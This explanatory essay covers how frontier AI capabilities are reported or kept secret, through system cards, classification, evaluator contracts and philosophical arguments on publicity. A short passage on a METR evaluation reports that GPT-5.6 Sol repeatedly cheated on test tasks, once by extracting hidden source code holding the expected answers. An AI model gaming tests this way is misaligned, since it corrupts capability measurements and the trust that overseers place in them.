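# Public Reporting of Frontier AI Capabilities and National Security Secrecy

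## What is reported about frontier AI, and what is kept secret?

A frontier model is an AI model at or near the highest general capability that exists at the time. "General" means that a single model can write software, answer scientific questions and help with office work. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer et al., 2025) notes that building one takes large amounts of data and computing power, so only a small number of companies do it. The models that count as frontier change quickly. The report's examples for March 2025 include Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek's R1, and newer models have since surpassed both.

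Some of these models' capabilities are dangerous if misused. For example, a model that finds security flaws for a program's maintainers can find the same flaws for a thief. Governments have to decide how to respond with little evidence. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which independent experts wrote with guidance from nominees of more than 30 countries, calls this an "evidence dilemma" because acting early may lock in measures that don't work, while waiting for proof may leave people exposed. The companies that build the models hold much of the missing evidence.

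### Tests and system cards

The basic unit of evidence is the capability evaluation, a test of what a model can do, especially in fields such as cyberattack or biological weapons. METR (2026), a research organisation that tests models for their developers, ran one in June 2026 on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The testers gave the model software tasks and tried to estimate its "time horizon", the length of task (measured by how long a skilled person would need) that it completes half the time. The model cheated repeatedly, in one task by extracting hidden source code that contained the expected answer. The estimated time horizon was about 11.3 hours when METR counted cheating as failure, more than 270 hours when it counted cheating as success, and 71 hours, with an error range from 13 to 11,400, when it excluded those attempts. METR did not consider any of these figures a robust measurement. A reader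 who sees only one headline number from a test like this learns very little, because the result depends so heavily on how the testers counted.

Developers report a model's test results, risks and safeguards in a document called a system card. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for its model Claude Mythos Preview is about 245 pages long. It covers tests on chemical and biological weapons, on hacking and on whether the model behaves as its makers intend, and it includes a section on the release decision. Anthropic decided against general release, mainly because the model could find and exploit previously unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers without human help. Outside groups, including some government bodies, ran part of the testing, but Anthropic wrote the card and chose what went into it.

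Developers have sometimes published safety reports late or not at all. Transformer's *We need to know what's happening with AI* recounts that in 2025 Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro weeks before publishing safety test results, and OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without a system card. California, New York and the European Union have since adopted reporting rules.

### Why the developer knows first

Anthropic gave its staff access to an early version of Mythos Preview on 24 February 2026, after a 24-hour review of whether the model might damage internal systems. The public could first read about the model's test results six weeks later, when Anthropic published the system card on 7 April. The interval was longer for GPT-4. OpenAI reported spending six months on safety research, risk assessment and further iteration before releasing it.

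Part of this delay is needed for testing, but a company also has other reasons to keep a strong model internal. AI Frontiers' *The Hidden AI Frontier* (2025) gives a commercial reason, which is that a model that speeds up research is worth more to a developer if its competitors can't rent it. *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) reports interviews in which 20 participants clearly addressed the point. Half expected companies to keep models capable of AI research internal, and only a fifth expected public deployment. These are the expectations of a small group, and participants also named pressures in the other direction, including the need for revenue, leaks, and a culture of boasting.

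The gap can also persist after a model is released. One participant predicted that companies would train a large model, never sell it, and use it to produce cheaper models for customers. In June 2026 Anthropic released one new model in two configurations. Claude Fable 5, for general use, has safeguards that block work in areas such as biology and cybersecurity. Claude Mythos 5, for a few trusted partners, has the relevant safeguards lifted, so members of the public who test Fable 5 will not find out what Mythos 5 can do in those areas.

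Developers themselves may not have complete findings on what their internal systems can do. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) notes that the public learns about a released model's capabilities at release or shortly after, but it is unclear whether developers assess their internal systems in the same way. They may instead learn what a model can do by using it. Regulators are in a worse position. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) reports that they cannot independently establish which internal systems exist or what those systems can do. Regulators need this information for oversight, but only oversight could compel companies to provide it.

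Companies can voluntarily give outsiders access to their internal models. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave METR access to their most capable ones for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. AI Frontiers suggests treating the months before a model's release as an "adaptation buffer", in which security firms use the model to find and repair weaknesses before attackers get anything comparable. This only works if someone outside the company knows about the model and most people don't yet have it.

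### Four reasons for withholding

People use the word "secret" for four arrangements that differ in who makes the decision and how, or whether, anyone can object to it.

Formal classification is the strictest form of secrecy. In the United States it rests on the White House's *Executive Order 13526* (2009), which lets an official classify information only if four conditions hold. The official must have classification authority. The government must own or control the information, or have produced it or commissioned it. The information must fall into a listed category, such as the vulnerabilities or capabilities of systems relating to national security. The official must also determine that disclosure could reasonably be expected to damage national security, and be able to identify or describe the damage. As the order is written, the second condition prevents an official from classifying a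 test that a company ran on its own model for its own purposes. Results from the government's own tests can meet that condition, and Executive Order 14409, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* of June 2026, provides for a classified process to measure models' cyber capabilities.

The 2009 order also has limits that the other three arrangements lack. Officials may not classify something to hide a violation of law, spare anyone embarrassment or restrain competition. They must set a date or event for declassification, by default within ten years and in most cases no later than 25, though ten years is a very long time in this field. People with authorised access can challenge a classification they think improper, and members of the public can ask for a declassification review. Appeals of both kinds go to a panel whose rulings only the President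 can overturn. Over 1,200 appeals are waiting, more than half of them because an agency missed its own deadline, according to *Reforming the "Court of Last Resort" for Declassification Decisions* (2026) from ISOO, the office that oversees the classification system. Someone who requests records under the Freedom of Information Act can also argue that they were improperly classified, because the exemption for secrets, reproduced in FOIA Wiki's *Exemption 1*, covers only material that is "in fact properly classified".

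A government can also decline to publish unclassified material. The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, renamed CAISSI in autumn 2026) tests models and used to publish its assessments. In June 2026 administration officials told it to stop publishing while it went on testing internally, according to people familiar with the matter cited in the Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* describes a second case, the voluntary framework for reviewing new models that the White House finalised by the beginning of August. Under it, neither the government nor the companies have to release the results or say whether a company took part.

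Semafor's *View* argues that the real use of the reviews is to give the government a head start on new offensive and defensive cyber capabilities, which any government would want to keep private. That seems a good reason to withhold the findings, but it's a weaker reason to withhold the standards that companies are supposed to meet.

An official can decline to publish without showing that publication would cause damage or setting a date for the secrecy to end. Outsiders can request the records and then sue. The advocacy group Protect Democracy did both over the White House framework and received 132 pages. In *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*, Marcus (2026) judges that these revealed the framework only "very partly".

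A company decides for itself what to keep as a trade secret. In *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, Charnock, Mehta Moreno and colleagues (2026) describe what a developer could lose by disclosing information about the models it uses internally. Figures on computing power would show competitors its research strategy and might push them to speed up their own work. Details of daily use would reveal how it builds its products. The authors also note that admitting to highly autonomous models with little human supervision could attract critics and regulators. Officials are not allowed to classify a document to avoid embarrassment, but a company can keep quiet for that reason and call it commercial confidentiality. Outsiders have no general procedure for contesting the claim, though a legislature can compel disclosure by law. Employees can also speak up, but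 at some personal risk, which is why Bommasani and colleagues want clear protection for whistleblowers.

The last arrangement is a contract between laboratory and tester. METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the published account. METR says this didn't change its conclusions. But it also says OpenAI could legally have blocked any conclusion about risk that rested on non-public information, so the public shouldn't rely on the evaluation as formal oversight. The terms for the Frontier Risk Report were better, because no company could veto publication. Any company could still withdraw silently before approving the use of its information, and could have details removed. METR admits that it left out some unflattering claims it considered neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant, and that its need for good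 relations with the companies affected its judgement calls.

METR (2026) describes confidentiality rules under which staff refer to each unreleased model by an animal codename. The rules also warn staff against confirming that they don't have access to a model, because listeners could use such denials to infer which models they do have. Without promises like these, a developer would be unlikely to share an unreleased model. But only the tester is in a position to contest the terms, and it relies on the developer for future access.

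More than one of these reasons can apply to a single finding. The Decoder's *US government now has pre-release access to AI models* reports CAISI agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, in addition to earlier ones with Anthropic and OpenAI, that allow testing in classified environments. A result from such a test might be a trade secret, covered by an agreement and marked classified, so a critic who successfully challenged one of these reasons for secrecy would still face the other two.

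### Who could know what

Suppose a developer discovers that its unreleased model can take over the control software of a common water pump, and manages it in seven trials out of ten. If the developer publishes everything, water companies get a warning and attackers get instructions. If everything stays secret, the instructions are safe, but most water companies hear nothing, and voters never learn that somebody weighed the risk to their water supply and chose a release date. "Publish or classify" forces a choice between two bad results, although the facts come apart quite easily. There is the fact that the capability exists and how strong it is. There is the method, meaning how someone produces the capability or uses it. There is the decision that the developer or the government took, and there are the rules they followed in taking it. Each of these could go to some audiences and not to others.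 For the pump, one defensible arrangement would be this:

| | Outside evaluators | Officials | Legislators | The public | Other states |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Existence and strength | Full results | Full results | Full results, in closed session | A warning and a rough level | The public warning; more for allies |
| Method | Full, under contract | Full | Enough to judge the decision | Nothing before a repair | Only allies that use the pump |
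| Decision | Full, with reasons | Full, with reasons | Full, with reasons | The decision and main reason | The public version |
| Rules | Full text | Full text | Full text | Full text | Full text |

People could reasonably dispute many of these cells. Attackers can learn what is worth trying from even a rough level, and a published threshold might help a developer keep a model just below it. Charnock and colleagues propose a simpler division for internal models, with summaries for the public and sensitive details for regulators and trusted third parties.

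The audiences are separate in practice, and even a friendly government and its legislators can have to wait. The director of the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), the British government body that tests frontier models, told the chair of a House of Commons committee in a letter that his institute had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before release, and that Anthropic had said no organisation outside the United States had access to Claude Mythos 5.1. ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, which quotes the letter, also relays a Politico report from September 2026 that the White House had asked both companies not to share their newest models with the institute until American authorities had tested them.

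If secrecy is decided cell by cell rather than as a whole, the first question is how democratic reporting can be while some cells stay closed to the public. The answer depends partly on how legitimate government relates to publicity, which is the requirement that the rules, reasons and actions of those in power be open to the people they affect. It also depends on whether a government can meet that requirement without revealing the secrets themselves. The column for other states raises the further question of whether openness between governments and democracy within them depend on each other, or whether two states could show each other a great deal about their AI systems while their citizens see none of it.

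## Why should a democratic government decide in public?

Publishing everything about the water pump would help attackers, so a government that publishes anything about it needs a reason. Philosophers have offered several since the eighteenth century. Most hold that officials shouldn't hide the rules they act on, but they disagree about what else people are entitled to know. Some of their arguments require a government to publish far more about a dangerous AI model than others do.

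### Kant's test

Immanuel Kant proposed a test for political action in *Perpetual Peace* (1795). An action that affects other people's rights is wrong, he wrote, if its maxim, the principle behind it, is incompatible with publicity. One of his examples is a state that promises to aid another while privately reserving the right to drop the promise if its own survival is at stake. Nobody would form an alliance with a state that announced this maxim. Kant took this need for secrecy as a sign that the plan is unjust.

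The test can show that a maxim is wrong, but not that it is right. Kant pointed out that a ruler with overwhelming power doesn't need to conceal his plans. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Publicity* (2005) makes the same point about a large state that wants to absorb a small neighbour and can announce its plan without endangering it, because it knows that no other state will intervene. An AI developer with no serious competitor and no regulator could likewise announce that it will release whatever it wants, but announcing this policy wouldn't make it fair.

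The test is also hypothetical. It concerns the maxim rather than the action, and its audience is an imagined public of rational people, so a government can pass it without publishing anything. Suppose an official writes the rule "withhold the method of attack until the manufacturer has repaired the flaw", decides that rational people would accept it, and keeps it secret. He may well be right about the rule, but no one else has checked it.

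David Luban argues, in a 1996 essay discussed in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, that officials are most likely to write policies that could withstand publicity if those policies will probably be made public. This turns Kant's thought experiment into a case for actual openness, but the case now depends on a claim about how officials behave, which could be false. Zinkin (2016) finds a stronger requirement in Kant's moral philosophy, a duty not to keep our maxims secret at all.

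Neither reading would force a government to publish everything it does. If the police announced the date of a raid on the mafia, the mafia would hide, yet nobody concludes that the raid is unjust. The police can instead announce a more general rule, for example that they may search without warning when a judge has approved it. The same is true for AI. Publishing the rule "don't tell anyone that this model can take over that pump" would reveal the secret, but a government could publish "withhold a flaw for up to ninety days while the manufacturer repairs it" and still achieve the rule's purpose. It could also publish "withhold whatever the security services think best", although that rule permits nearly anything. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, Kant didn't indicate how general a maxim should be, so the test can be far too strict or far too lenient depending on the wording.

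Luban suggests asking why publicity would defeat a policy. The defeat counts against the policy only if it happens at least partly for morally justifiable reasons. Publishing the pump attack would defeat the purpose of withholding it because criminals would use the instructions, and their motives deserve no weight. Suppose instead that an agency keeps the flaw secret so that it can use it against foreign water systems, and expects water companies at home to object if they learn that their own pumps will stay unrepaired. That objection is reasonable, so a policy that depends on avoiding it looks unjust. Because both policies keep the same flaw secret, an outsider can't tell from the agency's silence which one it is following.

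### From known rules to reasons

Henry Sidgwick, a nineteenth-century utilitarian, held that secrecy can justify an action that would be wrong if done openly. He was thinking of practices such as lying, which might do good in rare cases but would do great harm if everyone felt free to copy them. He added that this opinion should itself be kept fairly secret. An official who took his advice could hide a dangerous AI capability to prevent panic, and then assure the public that the government never hides capabilities.

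In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), John Rawls argues that people choosing the basic principles of justice for a society must do so on the understanding that everyone will know what they are. *Publicity in morality* (2010) describes a corresponding requirement that moral rules be suitable for wide knowledge, for moral education and for justifying one's behaviour to others. Applied to frontier AI, a condition like this would require the rules for testing, release and secrecy to be public. It would not require test results to be public, since people can know the principles they live under without knowing what every agency has found.

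Amy Gutmann and Dennis Thompson go further in *Democracy and Disagreement* (1996). They argue that officials should publish both their reasons for a decision and the information citizens need to assess those reasons. "We allowed the release because the safeguards are adequate" is a reason, but nobody can assess it without some idea of what the safeguards have to stop and how often they failed in testing. Some of this information will be dangerous to publish. Gutmann and Thompson accept secrecy where citizens have been able to debate the case for it. This idea leads to second-order publicity, which means deciding openly what may stay secret.

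### Bentham's burden of proof

The English philosopher and jurist Jeremy Bentham, in *On Publicity*, called secrecy "an instrument of conspiracy" and argued that it shouldn't be the system of a regular government. He was writing about legislative assemblies, and his reasons were practical. Members are more likely to do their duty if the public is watching. Voters can judge candidates by what they did in office. An assembly that publishes its debates can also learn from outsiders who know things its members don't.

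He allowed exceptions where publicity would favour the plans of an enemy, hurt innocent people unnecessarily, or punish guilty people too severely. The exception for enemies easily covers instructions for attacking a pump. Its limits are much harder to set, because almost any fact about a frontier model could help some adversary a little, and officials who only had to mention an enemy could withhold almost anything.

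Writing about foreign policy in *The Principles of International Law*, Bentham placed the burden of proof on the defenders of secrecy, who have to describe a case in which openness may produce "a specific mischief". American classification rules contain a similar requirement, but it doesn't cover unclassified material such as the White House's framework for reviewing AI models. Bentham's standard suggests that this is the wrong way round, because officials have to identify the harm of disclosure when they classify material but not when they withhold it without classifying it.

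Opponents of publicity in Bentham's day argued that the public was too ignorant to judge public business. Bentham replied that people will judge their government anyway, and that keeping them uninformed only ensures that they judge it badly. His reply has some force for AI, where people already hold opinions about dangerous models and get many of them from companies with products to sell. It works better for decisions, such as who approved a release and against whose advice, than for technical questions that take years of training to understand, such as how to interpret test scores.

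### What must a citizen be able to find out?

Lazar's *Legitimacy, Authority, and Democratic Duties of Explanation* (2022) gives the most detailed recent argument for deciding in public. It is mainly about governments and companies that use AI systems to make decisions about people, such as whether to grant bail or remove an online post. But its core argument concerns governing power in general, so it also applies to decisions about which AI models to release.

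Lazar separates the justification of power into what it is used for, how it is used and who uses it. A wise decision satisfies only the first of these. If a government secretly blocks a dangerous model, and blocking it was correct, people can still ask whether it followed known rules and whether the person who gave the order had the right to give it. Lazar concludes that governing power must meet a publicity requirement, which means that a reasonably competent member of the community must be able to determine that those who govern do so legitimately and with proper authority.

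Lazar illustrates the point about authority with an imaginary town that appoints 100 litter constables by a secret random draw and keeps no record. The next day, one of them orders you to pick up some litter. Neither of you can prove the appointment happened, so he argues that the town has failed to give the constable authority. Even if the constable does have authority and merely lacks evidence of it, the constable would be useless, since anyone could claim to be one.

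To meet this requirement, officials must be able to explain their decisions when called on, but they don't have to explain every decision as they make it. They can often explain a whole system of decisions instead of each case. Lazar thinks nobody fully understands how the largest AI models produce their results, but he doesn't require an account of a model's internal workings. He wants to know what procedure people followed, what evidence they used, what reasons they gave and who was responsible. An agency could supply all of this about the pump without explaining how to break into one.

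Some company decisions may count as governing. Lazar defines governing as settling, implementing and enforcing the norms by which an institution works, and he argues that technology companies often do this, sometimes on behalf of the state and sometimes because the state has left a gap. A company that keeps a model in its own laboratory doesn't obviously fit this definition. The case is stronger when a company decides which hospitals and water companies get a powerful defensive tool and which have to wait, as Anthropic did when it gave its Mythos models to selected partners. Reasonable people could still call that an ordinary choice of customers. If they are right, the duty to explain falls on the government that permits the choice.

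A further objection is that results matter more than explanations. A patient would choose a treatment that works for unknown reasons over a well-understood one that works less well, and perhaps citizens should likewise defer to government experts who keep dangerous models in check. Lazar replies that deference is reasonable in medicine because trials measure whether the treatment works, patients have good grounds for trusting their doctors, and doctor and patient want the same outcome. Secret AI reviews do poorly on all three. Outsiders cannot compare the reviewers' predictions with what later happened, the public has little history with the reviewers, and a government that wants cyber weapons does not fully share the interests of a water company.

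For military secrets, Lazar proposes that explanations go to the people's elected representatives in a secure setting. This is a sensible way to keep enemies from listening, but it only enables the representatives to determine whether power is legitimate, while the publicity requirement was about what citizens can determine. Citizens would still need some grounds for thinking that their representatives were fully informed and asked hard questions.

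### Consent, accountability and the correction of errors

These writers rely on three different claims about what publicity is for: people can't consent to power they don't know about, officials behave better when someone can hold them to account, and outsiders catch mistakes. A government could serve one of these purposes and fail the others, so it helps to work out what each requires for a single AI capability.

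One reason to decide in public is that voters can't give meaningful consent to a policy they don't know about. Lazar compares democratic authorisation to one person's consent to what another does. Uninformed consent has doubtful moral force, and people can withdraw consent only if they know it is still in effect. Voters should therefore know that their government tests models for dangerous capabilities, that it sometimes lets a company release a model despite a known risk, who decides, and by what rules. They also need a rough idea of how serious the risks have become. Someone who voted for secret testing when models could barely write a working program hasn't agreed to the same arrangement for models that find flaws in major operating systems. Voters need this information while the policy is still in force.

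People can consent without knowing the method, as patients consent to surgery without learning to operate. They also don't need to know every result, as long as they know what kind of results the government is withholding. A company can't obtain this consent through its terms of service. Lazar doubts such agreements because they affect people who never signed them and because refusing often isn't a realistic choice. The first reason applies especially to the pump, since a town's residents drink the water whether or not they have ever used a chatbot.

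Accountability has different requirements. To hold an official responsible for the release, someone needs to know which rule applied, what the official knew at the time, what he decided and why, and must be able to impose a consequence. All of this can happen afterwards if somebody kept a record, and much of it can happen in private. A legislator who learns in a secret session that an agency ignored seven successful attacks out of ten can cut its budget without telling anyone which pump was involved. But it must be clear who made the decision. If the White House and a company can each say that the other chose the release date, publishing the full technical results wouldn't help anybody work out whom to blame.

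Correcting errors requires the most technical detail but a smaller audience. To notice a problem like the one METR had with cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol, an outsider would need the scoring rules and ideally the records of what the model did. For dangerous capabilities, these are the materials that most need protection, so they might go only to a few rival evaluators under contract.

But a small group can miss things, and nobody knows in advance who holds the missing fact. An engineer at a rural water company might know that most pumps of this type have a manual cut-off, which makes the attack nearly harmless, or that her company removed its cut-offs years ago. She can't correct the assessment if she never hears that it exists. Even a vague public warning is therefore useful for finding errors, although it contains no data. Corrections also need to come before a developer releases a model for anyone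 to download, because the copies can't be recalled afterward.

A closed briefing helps legislators hold officials accountable but gives the public no information on which to base its consent. A long system card may help specialists find errors, but it doesn't let voters remove anyone from office. If the government publishes only its rules, voters can consent to them but can't see whether officials follow them.

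### Can openness do harm?

Political theorists who value democracy have raised serious doubts about openness. Simone Chambers's *Behind Closed Doors* (2004) examines how it affects the quality of reasoning. Speakers in a closed room may bargain over narrow interests because nobody outside will hear them. In front of a mass audience, they are tempted instead to flatter listeners, simplify and avoid admitting doubt. Chambers calls the result plebiscitary reason. In a televised meeting on whether to release an AI model, for example, an official who thinks the risk is small but uncertain would have a strong incentive to call the model either perfectly safe or a catastrophe.

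The political theorist Jon Elster's idea of the "civilizing force of hypocrisy" is a partial answer to Chambers. People who speak in public have to appeal to the general good even if they care only about their own, and this limits what they can ask for. But they can still talk nonsense while doing so, as Chambers fears. A better answer is that her criticism concerns live audiences. Officials can argue freely in private and then publish the decision, the reasons and any dissent, which would keep them accountable without making them deliberate in front of an audience.

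Even a duty to publish afterwards can change what officials write down. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy observes that civil servants may behave better if they know that citizens can request their documents, but may also talk about awkward matters instead of writing them down. Officials at an AI agency could likewise leave their frankest doubts about a model out of the file. Rules on what officials must record reduce this problem but cannot cover every conversation.

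Openness also helps some observers more than others. Bentham, a great advocate of publicity, thought secret ballots were generally better for elections, because open voting exposes voters to pressure from people whose interests conflict with the public's. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy applies the same reasoning to parliaments, where lobbyists can follow each vote more closely than most constituents do. It suggests that legislatures could publish vote totals while keeping individual votes anonymous. A panel of AI evaluators might similarly announce that three of its nine members opposed a release, without naming them. The public would learn that the case was disputed, and the developer wouldn't learn whom to pressure next time.

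In *A Question of Trust*, her 2002 Reith Lectures for the BBC, Onora O'Neill objected that transparency removes secrecy but not deception. People who know that the public will read their words may write evasively or distort the truth, and large amounts of unsorted information can leave readers more confused than before. She said that restoring trust depends more on reducing lies than on reducing secrecy. An AI developer can mislead the public in this way by publishing hundreds of accurate pages in which the one result that ought to worry people is hard to find.

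Bentham's case for publicity never depended on disclosure automatically producing trust, and O'Neill is right that it doesn't. *Vigilance and Confidence* (2017) interprets him as recommending a general distrust of public authorities, combined with trust in the particular institutions and officials who prove that they deserve it. On this view, publicity succeeds when it makes people trust a reliable tester more and an unreliable one less, even if average trust goes down. O'Neill's argument does change the kind of disclosure worth asking for, since a short statement that an independent evaluator can check is more useful than a long one that nobody can.

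Some readers may have all the information they need and still be unable to act on it. Catharina Lindstedt and Daniel Naurin (2010) studied corruption across countries in *Transparency Is Not Enough* and concluded that publishing information does little unless people can receive it and act on it, for example through education and free elections. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro weeks before publishing its safety results. Although anyone could see that the results were missing, nobody could make the company wait, because it had broken no rule that a court would enforce.

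Power to act is also of little use without information. The group Protect Democracy could use its legal right to request the White House framework only because it knew the framework existed. It therefore makes sense to match disclosures to someone's power to respond. If water companies can switch off a vulnerable pump, a warning to them is worth more than a detailed report to people who can't act on it.

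### Do people accept decisions more when they can see them?

Political scientists have tested whether openness makes government decisions more acceptable, and the results are less encouraging than governments often expect.

In *Do We Really Want to Know?*, Jenny de Fine Licht (2011) used an experiment to study openness about how officials decide which patients or treatments get limited health care money. Openness tended to weaken people's trust in health care, plausibly because participants hadn't thought much about the trade-offs until the information drew their attention to them. A frank report on a dangerous AI model might similarly tell people that officials accepted some risk to their water supply in exchange for faster medical research, and many of them would have been happier not knowing.

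Later experiments give a more favourable picture. In *When Does Transparency Generate Legitimacy?*, De Fine Licht, Naurin and colleagues (2014) asked participants to read short descriptions of representatives making decisions in a school. The descriptions varied in how open the process was and whether the representatives justified the decision afterwards. Openness could increase acceptance, but giving careful reasons after a closed meeting usually worked about as well. An open process did better only when the representatives came close to the ideal of listening to each other and responding to arguments.

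Neither setting involves national security. *Why So Secretive?* (Myrick 2020) comes closer, with survey experiments on American attitudes to secrecy in foreign policy. Its results suggest that people who dislike secrecy in principle still judge a secret operation largely by whether it succeeded. This should worry anyone who relies on public disapproval to limit secrecy, because an agency that controls which outcomes the public hears about can announce the attacks it prevented without mentioning the ones it missed.

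Reviews of the wider research suggest these mixed results are typical. Maria Cucciniello, Gregory Porumbescu and Stephan Grimmelikhuijsen (2017), in *25 Years of Transparency Research*, found better evidence that government transparency increases participation, improves financial management and reduces corruption than that it increases trust or perceived legitimacy. The experiments are also limited because participants had nothing at stake when they read an invented story about a school. People might react differently to a real decision about a model that could cut off their water.

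Polls show that Americans want someone to control AI risks, but provide less evidence of their views on secrecy. In a 2025 survey by Gallup and the Special Competitive Studies Project, a non-profit organisation that works on technology and national security, 80% of American adults wanted the government to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if this slowed development. Most also favoured safety tests by independent experts. Someone could hold both views and still accept that the test results should stay secret. To learn what people think about disclosure, a pollster would have to present the trade-off, for example by asking whether they would want a public warning about the pump if the warning gave attackers a hint.

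All of these studies measure perceived legitimacy, meaning whether people regard a decision or an institution as rightful, which is separate from whether it is rightful. A skilled liar can raise perceived legitimacy without making a decision any more rightful, and an honest agency can lose public support by reporting its own failures, even though it ought to report them. Even if openness reduced approval in every experiment, Gutmann and Thompson could still say that a government owes citizens the reasons for its decisions.

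The two aren't completely independent, though. Lazar argues that relations of equality exist partly in how people understand them, so someone who cannot tell whether those in power treat her as an equal doesn't enjoy equality with them. Yet he also says that mistakenly believing she is not an equal wouldn't be enough to destroy that equality. It depends on whether she could find out, which a satisfaction survey doesn't measure. The 2014 experiments show how easily an agency could confuse the two. It could meet in private, publish a well-written justification for each release, and see public acceptance rise even if no one outside could check whether the justification was true.

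## When can government secrecy be democratic?

People may accept a decision that officials made in secret, but their acceptance doesn't settle whether the officials had any right to secrecy. *Democratic Secrecy* (1999), by the political theorist Dennis F. Thompson, explains why this question is difficult. Some policies that citizens want would fail if officials announced them, yet citizens can't hold officials to account for policies they can't see. Thompson saw this as a conflict within democracy itself, since the citizens who want a policy to succeed are also supposed to judge it.

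Asking the public to approve a secret operation in advance may not help, because describing it well enough to win consent usually ruins it. Thompson compared this problem to Heisenberg's uncertainty principle in physics, as the legal scholar David Pozen recalls in *Deep Secrecy* (2010). Officials can believe the public would approve of what they are hiding, but they can never be certain.

### Deciding in public what to hide

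One possible solution is to disclose the policy later, when disclosure no longer does harm. Another is to disclose it now, but only in general terms. The philosopher Dorota Mokrosinska discusses the problems with both in *Why states have no right to privacy* (2018). Citizens who learn of a policy afterwards can identify wrongdoing and hold the policymakers to account, but they have little chance to put things right. Disclosing the policy in general terms informs citizens in time, but Thompson himself admitted that a judgement about a general policy often misses whatever is controversial about a particular use of it. For example, someone might support the rule "officials may delay the release of dangerous models" without suspecting that officials had used it to protect a favoured company from a competitor.

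Thompson's fuller answer is second-order publicity, under which officials admit that they are withholding something, explain in general terms why, and disclose how they decide. In *Democracy and Disagreement*, he and Gutmann allowed a government to hide the details of a policy, but not the policy itself or the fact that it is hiding the details. Citizens must be able to decide in advance whether the policy is justified, and to review the details after officials have carried it out. In *On Combating the Abuse of State Secrecy* (2007), Rahul Sagar, a critic of the idea, gives the example of a government that wants secret prisons. It would have to win public approval for having them, but wouldn't have to discuss any particular prison.

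Democratic secrecy requires more than a published rule. Anyone can read the American rules on classification, but a president issued them by executive order and nobody voted on them. Kitrosser (2007) argues in *Secrecy and Separated Powers* that a secrecy policy should override executive privilege, the president's claim to withhold information from the other branches, when it comes out of the kind of public argument that the Constitution generally demands. A rule that the president wrote alone lacks that standing, and the next president can rewrite it.

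### How deep is a secret?

The sociologist Kim Lane Scheppele introduced the distinction between shallow and deep secrets in a 1988 book about disputes between private parties. An employee who knows that her boss held a closed meeting about her performance faces a shallow secret. She doesn't know what the boss said, but she can ask. If she never learns that the meeting took place, the secret is deep, and she doesn't know there is anything to ask about. Gutmann and Thompson later applied the distinction to governments.

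Pozen objects that state secrets rarely fit into two categories, because a few officials may know everything while others have suspicions and most citizens have no idea. He instead measures a secret's depth on a scale, based on how many people know that something is hidden, what kinds of people they are, how much they know, and how soon they find out.

Suppose a naval intelligence unit tests an unreleased AI model and finds that the model can estimate submarines' positions from public data on shipping, weather and sea temperature. The unit quietly persuades the developer to postpone the release. Only five officers and a few of the developer's staff know about this, and nobody else has reason to ask.

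If the unit briefs sixty more officers, the secret becomes slightly less deep, because any of them might leak it or notice that the model did well only because the test used old patrol routes. But they all work for the navy and want its submarines to stay hidden.

The unit then tells a lawyer from the justice ministry, an official from the science ministry who wants the model for ocean research, and two legislators from rival parties. These four will probably have more effect than the sixty did. The lawyer will ask what power a naval unit has to delay a company's product, and the science official will ask whether the developer could release the model without the dangerous ability. Pozen makes the same point with a hypothetical CIA plot to assassinate a foreign prime minister, in which telling a handful of Justice Department lawyers might be enough to stop the plot. He thinks the diversity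 of the group that shares a secret matters more than its size.

The public still knows nothing, but if the government announces that it has asked a developer to postpone a model for military security reasons, the secret becomes shallow, because citizens know that something is missing and can roughly guess what sort of thing it is. Adding that the model can find naval vessels would make the secret shallower, but foreign navies would also learn what to try.

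Late disclosure can undo all of this. An announcement two years later, when the developer has already abandoned the model, comes too late for anyone to influence the decision. Pozen cares most about the period when officials are still forming the policy. If the legislators hear before the unit makes its request and the public hears within a week, somebody can still object, and the method for finding a submarine remains secret.

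A secret's depth matters partly because people can't request records or sue, as Protect Democracy did, over something they have never heard of. The keepers of a deep secret also never have to defend it to anyone outside their circle.

Pozen takes the case for deep secrecy seriously. An intelligence service can combine small, harmless-looking facts into a revealing picture, so even the outline of a secret may help an adversary. But anyone who relies on this argument assumes that the people keeping a secret are the right people to judge its value. The naval unit knows better than anyone what a hidden submarine is worth, but it has no special insight into what ocean scientists lose when the model stays in the laboratory, or how to weigh that loss against the navy's. Pozen therefore recommends that officials who can't tell the public in advance consult another branch of government. If that isn't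 feasible, they should consult other agencies, or at least organise a real debate within their own.

### Can an overseer tell whether a secret is justified?

Bringing more people into a secret helps only if they can find out what they need to know. In *Secrets and Leaks* (2013), Sagar doubts that they can. Legislators and judges lack the relevant information and the ability to assess how much harm disclosure would do, so they often defer to the executive when it claims to need secrecy.

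Sagar's 2007 article argues that someone has to estimate the harm of disclosing a secret before anyone can say whether keeping it is justified. Nobody can do this in public without revealing the secret, so democracies leave it to the executive, the party that citizens want to check. Sagar compares this to asking a suspect to provide the evidence. Counting secrets cannot replace the estimate, because a government with millions of them may have far too many or as many as it needs.

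He thinks second-order publicity has the same flaw. Giving reasons for a secret can itself be harmful, which is why intelligence agencies sometimes refuse to confirm or deny that a secret exists. If the executive decides which reasons are safe to give, it can offer very general ones or none. William Colby, a former director of the CIA, told Congress that publishing even a single figure for the intelligence budget would start a debate about what the figure included and why it had changed, which would soon lead to descriptions of the agencies' work. Colby may have been right, but voters need to debate why spending has changed if they are to control it.

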